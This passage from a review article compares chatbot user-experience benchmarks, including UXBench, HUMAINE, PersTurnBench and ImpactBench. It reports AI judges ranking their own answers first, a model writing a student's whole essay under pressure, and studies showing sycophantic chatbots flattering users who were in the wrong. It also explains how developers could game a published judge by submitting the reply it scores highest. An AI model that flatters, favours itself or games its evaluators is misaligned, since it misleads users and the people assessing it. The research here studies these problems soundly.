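As judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each ranked their own answers first among 18 models. The paper calls this a strong bias of AI judges toward themselves, but in direct comparisons Claude Opus 4.7 preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to its own 74% of the time.

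The trained judge is more trustworthy than these because it was trained on data from real users and scored 77.2% on UX Judge, higher than every general model. But those users all used the same Chinese assistant, so GPT-5.2's result may partly reflect how Chinese users expect a chat to sound.

The judge also approved 27.6% of the bad cases in UX Judge. If it approved bad answers at the same rate elsewhere, a model that disappointed every user would still score about 28%. Yet the best score on UX Recovery, from Claude Opus 4.6, was 12.8%. The judge must be much stricter with replies to complaints than with the answers used to check it, and its accuracy on UX Judge doesn't show whether that strictness is justified.

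For UX Recovery, the researchers sorted the replies by strategy. Models apologized in 46% of replies and went straight to a correction in under 4%. DeepSeek V3, one of the two worst performers, relied most on asking the user what was wrong. The researchers conclude that people who complain usually want a fix more than another question. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from comparing families of models, which differ in many other ways.

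### Newer models, slightly happier users

Hong and colleagues also asked whether experience improves with capability. Across 16 models, the correlation between release date and UX Eval score was 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.85. Without the small, cheap models, it was 0.48 and no longer significant. They call the trend positive but weak.

Release date is only a rough measure of capability, because a new budget model can be weaker than last year's flagship. The trend is often clearer within a family. DeepSeek rose from 35.9% with V3 to 49.7% with V4 Pro, and Claude Opus rose from 37.9% with 4.5 to 44.5% with 4.7. OpenAI's models fell from 37.1% with GPT-5.1 to 30.8% with GPT-5.2, then rose to 41.2% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 still scored well below the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro (50.8%). So capability seems to help, but differences in style between companies can outweigh a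 generation or two of progress, at least with this judge.

The team used the same judge to score nine models on three English-language benchmarks of open-ended requests. Rank correlations with UX Eval, calculated from the published scores, are 0.73 for Arena-Hard, 0.60 for WildBench and 0.49 for AlpacaEval. Someone choosing a model by those benchmarks would have done better than chance on UXBench, although using the same judge probably inflates the correlations.

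Hong and colleagues also suggest that people may expect more as models improve. If so, satisfaction could stay flat even as the answers get better. A test that replays old requests can't detect this, because the expectations belong to the users who made the requests.

UXBench has other limits. Tencent made the judge's base model and also has a model in the ranking, Hunyuan 3, though it came only tenth on UX Eval. The users had opted in to sharing their logs, so they may have been more relaxed about privacy than most. Each model writes a single reply through an API, so the score leaves out much of the user experience, including the app's layout, the wait for a reply, the message limits and the price.

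### Three other measures

Asking models to work out what kind of user they were dealing with raised their accuracy on UX Judge by 4.5 points on average, so satisfaction depends partly on the person. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (PersTurnBench), Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to predict what a particular user would think. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), who work at the recruitment site Prolific, instead ask large numbers of people in a project called HUMAINE, which they describe in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), from a team based at the MIT Media Lab, describes a way to assess whether the answers are good for people.

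| Measure | Who talks to the model | Who judges | What it observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UXBench | Logged users of one Chinese assistant | A model trained on users' feedback | Whether a new reply would probably have pleased the user |
| HUMAINE | 23,404 paid people in the US and UK | The same people | Which of two models they prefer, overall and on four qualities |
| PersTurnBench | 90 users in recorded Chinese planning conversations | A model that has seen each user's earlier ratings | How satisfied that user would probably be |
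| ImpactBench | A model playing teenagers and adults | Another model, using criteria from experts and existing benchmarks | Whether replies show helpful or harmful behavior |

Only HUMAINE shows the new answers to the people who asked for them. Participants choose their own topic, exchange at least three messages with two unnamed models side by side, then compare the models. They see the answers appear live, so slowness can affect their choice, but they don't pay for the models or use the companies' own apps.

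Each message goes to both models, which keeps the comparison even but can make the chat unnatural. If one model asks how many guests are coming and the other proposes a menu, the reply "six" fits only the first conversation.

HUMAINE's main finding is that model rankings vary with users' age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, came first among Americans under 35 but tenth among British people aged 55 and over. Small samples would shift any ranking somewhat, but the groups were of similar size, and the shifts for ethnicity and politics were only 1.3 and 1.5 places. A ranking based on whoever chooses to vote could therefore mislead older users in particular.

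Participants declared an overall tie in only 10% of comparisons, but a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65%. Petrova and colleagues point out that ordinary conversations may not bring out these differences. A request for a recipe, for example, rarely tests a model's ethics. The models in the paper date from 2025, but the project keeps adding new ones. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) counts 174,000 votes on 33 models in its data.

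PersTurnBench uses real users' ratings of 6,474 replies about recipes, gifts, travel and learning new skills. A model summarizes each user's preferences, such as whether they want detailed steps, from their ratings on other kinds of task, and then predicts their rating of a new reply. Its predictions correlated at 0.36 with the real ratings, compared with 0.21 for the best judge that had no information about the user.

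But copying the score the same user gave to the nearest earlier reply already reached 0.33. Much of the agreement may therefore come from knowing which users rate generously, which doesn't help in choosing between models that all answer the same users. The full method had a clearer advantage at spotting dissatisfied users. Wang, Guo and colleagues recommend the benchmark as a cheap first screening before a study with real people, and the correlations are too low to justify using it for more than that.

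ImpactBench ran 48,540 conversations of up to six turns in which simulated users put ten models under pressure. The models showed the desired behavior in 68.7% of the tests for desired behaviors and avoided the harmful behavior in 53.1% of the tests for harmful ones. Because the simulated users were trying to provoke failures, these figures don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

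GPT-5.6 Luna judged the conversations, and the two highest-scoring models were GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna itself. Given the UXBench results, that is a reason for caution. However, the judge only had to decide whether a described behavior was present, which depends less on taste than choosing the better answer does. Its decisions matched the majority view in 83.3% of the cases reviewed by several human experts.

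### When people like what doesn't help them

In ImpactBench, the models did worst on learning. They showed the behavior that helps people learn in 46% of tests and avoided the behavior that hinders learning in only 16%. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. It first asked for the student's own ideas. Under pressure, it then wrote the whole essay, "ready to paste in", and a real student might well have clicked "like" on that response.

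In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) give much stronger evidence that user satisfaction and benefit can diverge, because they tested real people. They first found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. When Reddit users had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

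The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to measure how this affects users. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had set the chatbot either to affirm the user or not to. People who talked to the affirming version were about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

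Participants also trusted the flattering version more, were more inclined to use it again, and rated the quality of its answers about 9% higher (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). A benchmark based on those ratings would have ranked it higher.

Nobody established who was at fault in these conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel vindicated. But the researchers assigned people to the two versions at random, so the chatbot caused the difference, not the facts of the quarrels. The study measured intentions just after the chat, so it doesn't show whether anyone skipped an apology as a result.

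Any measure based on approval can reward sycophancy, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update. UXBench carries the same risk. One of the paper's examples of a good opening is "You are right. What I said earlier was inaccurate." That is a fine reply when the user is right, but the judge predicts whether users will be pleased, so it could also reward the reply when they are wrong.

ImpactBench avoids this by scoring behavior against set criteria, but this requires someone to decide what is good for people. In one test, a simulated user torn between two jobs kept demanding a definite answer, and GPT-5.6 Terra eventually wrote, "Turn down this offer." ImpactBench counts this as a failure to respect the user's autonomy, though many people would say the model answered the question. On four criteria that several experts applied to the same conversations, pairs of experts agreed only 44% to 73% of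 the time.

### The case for testing real use, and what stands in the way

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, argue that benchmarks should start from what people do with assistants. They used a survey of Danish workers and data on over four million Claude prompts to identify six common uses:

- summarizing
- technical help
- reviewing someone's work
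- structuring data
- generating text
- finding information

They then looked for benchmarks that test each one and found none dedicated to reviewing work or structuring data, although asking for comments on a draft is an ordinary request. They also want benchmarks to reflect how much time and effort a model saves, which exam scores don't measure.

Miller and Tang's list depends on whose use they counted. Both of its sources describe tasks from people's jobs, and Miller and Tang sorted them by hand. In HUMAINE, 71.5% of conversations were requests for information and only 2.4% were for technical help, with health the most common subject. Participants were choosing a topic for a paid study, so their mix isn't quite natural either. If everyday use is mostly looking things up, the knowledge that MMLU tests matters more than Miller and Tang's list suggests, even if the test's multiple-choice format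 doesn't resemble a chat.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues connect their project to a call by Laura Weidinger and colleagues for an "evaluation science", in which researchers would tie scores to real-world performance, keep refining their measures and agree on common standards. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues make the related argument that some harms come only from repetition or appear only after several turns. For example, a month of encouraging replies could make someone dependent, even though any one of them may be harmless. Six simulated turns are also too few to show that kind of harm, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to combine simulations with evidence from real users.

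HUMAINE suggests that the cost of measuring experience is manageable. Participants earned £9 an hour and typically took 15 minutes per comparison, or £2.25 each, so the study's 24,000 or so comparisons cost roughly £54,000 in pay. Each of the 28 models took part in about 1,700 comparisons, so testing a new model as thoroughly would cost about £3,900, plus fees and staff. A company that trains such models could easily afford that, but it would be a real expense for a university group that wants to cover every release. Petrova and colleagues give their budget as one reason for limiting the study to the US and UK. Following people for months would cost more, as would testing whole apps the way ChatBench's participants tested a plain chatbot.

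Privacy is a harder problem to solve with money. People are least likely to share the conversations in which experience matters most, such as those about an illness or a marriage. Tencent rightly asked for consent and removed identifying details, but this probably leaves such conversations underrepresented. Outside researchers mostly have to use what companies choose to release.

Real use also can't be repeated exactly, because both the users and the products change. UXBench and PersTurnBench avoid this problem by keeping a conversation fixed and replacing only the last reply, so every model responds to the same context. However, no user reacts to the new reply. If a model asks a good question, nobody answers it, and the model gets credit only if the judge recognizes that the question was good.

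Developers can also optimize against a published judge. Hong and colleagues have released theirs, which lets others check their work but also lets a developer generate several replies and submit the one the judge scores highest. If every reply were bad and the judge approved each with an independent probability of 27.6%, at least one of five would be approved 1 − 0.724⁵ ≈ 80% of the time. The actual gain would be smaller, because a judge that rejects one flattering reply will probably reject the next. Training a model to score well with the judge could have a similar effect without any visible selection.

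Keeping the judge private and retraining it on new feedback would make this harder. But only the companies that run assistants have a steady supply of that feedback, and they would be grading their own products.
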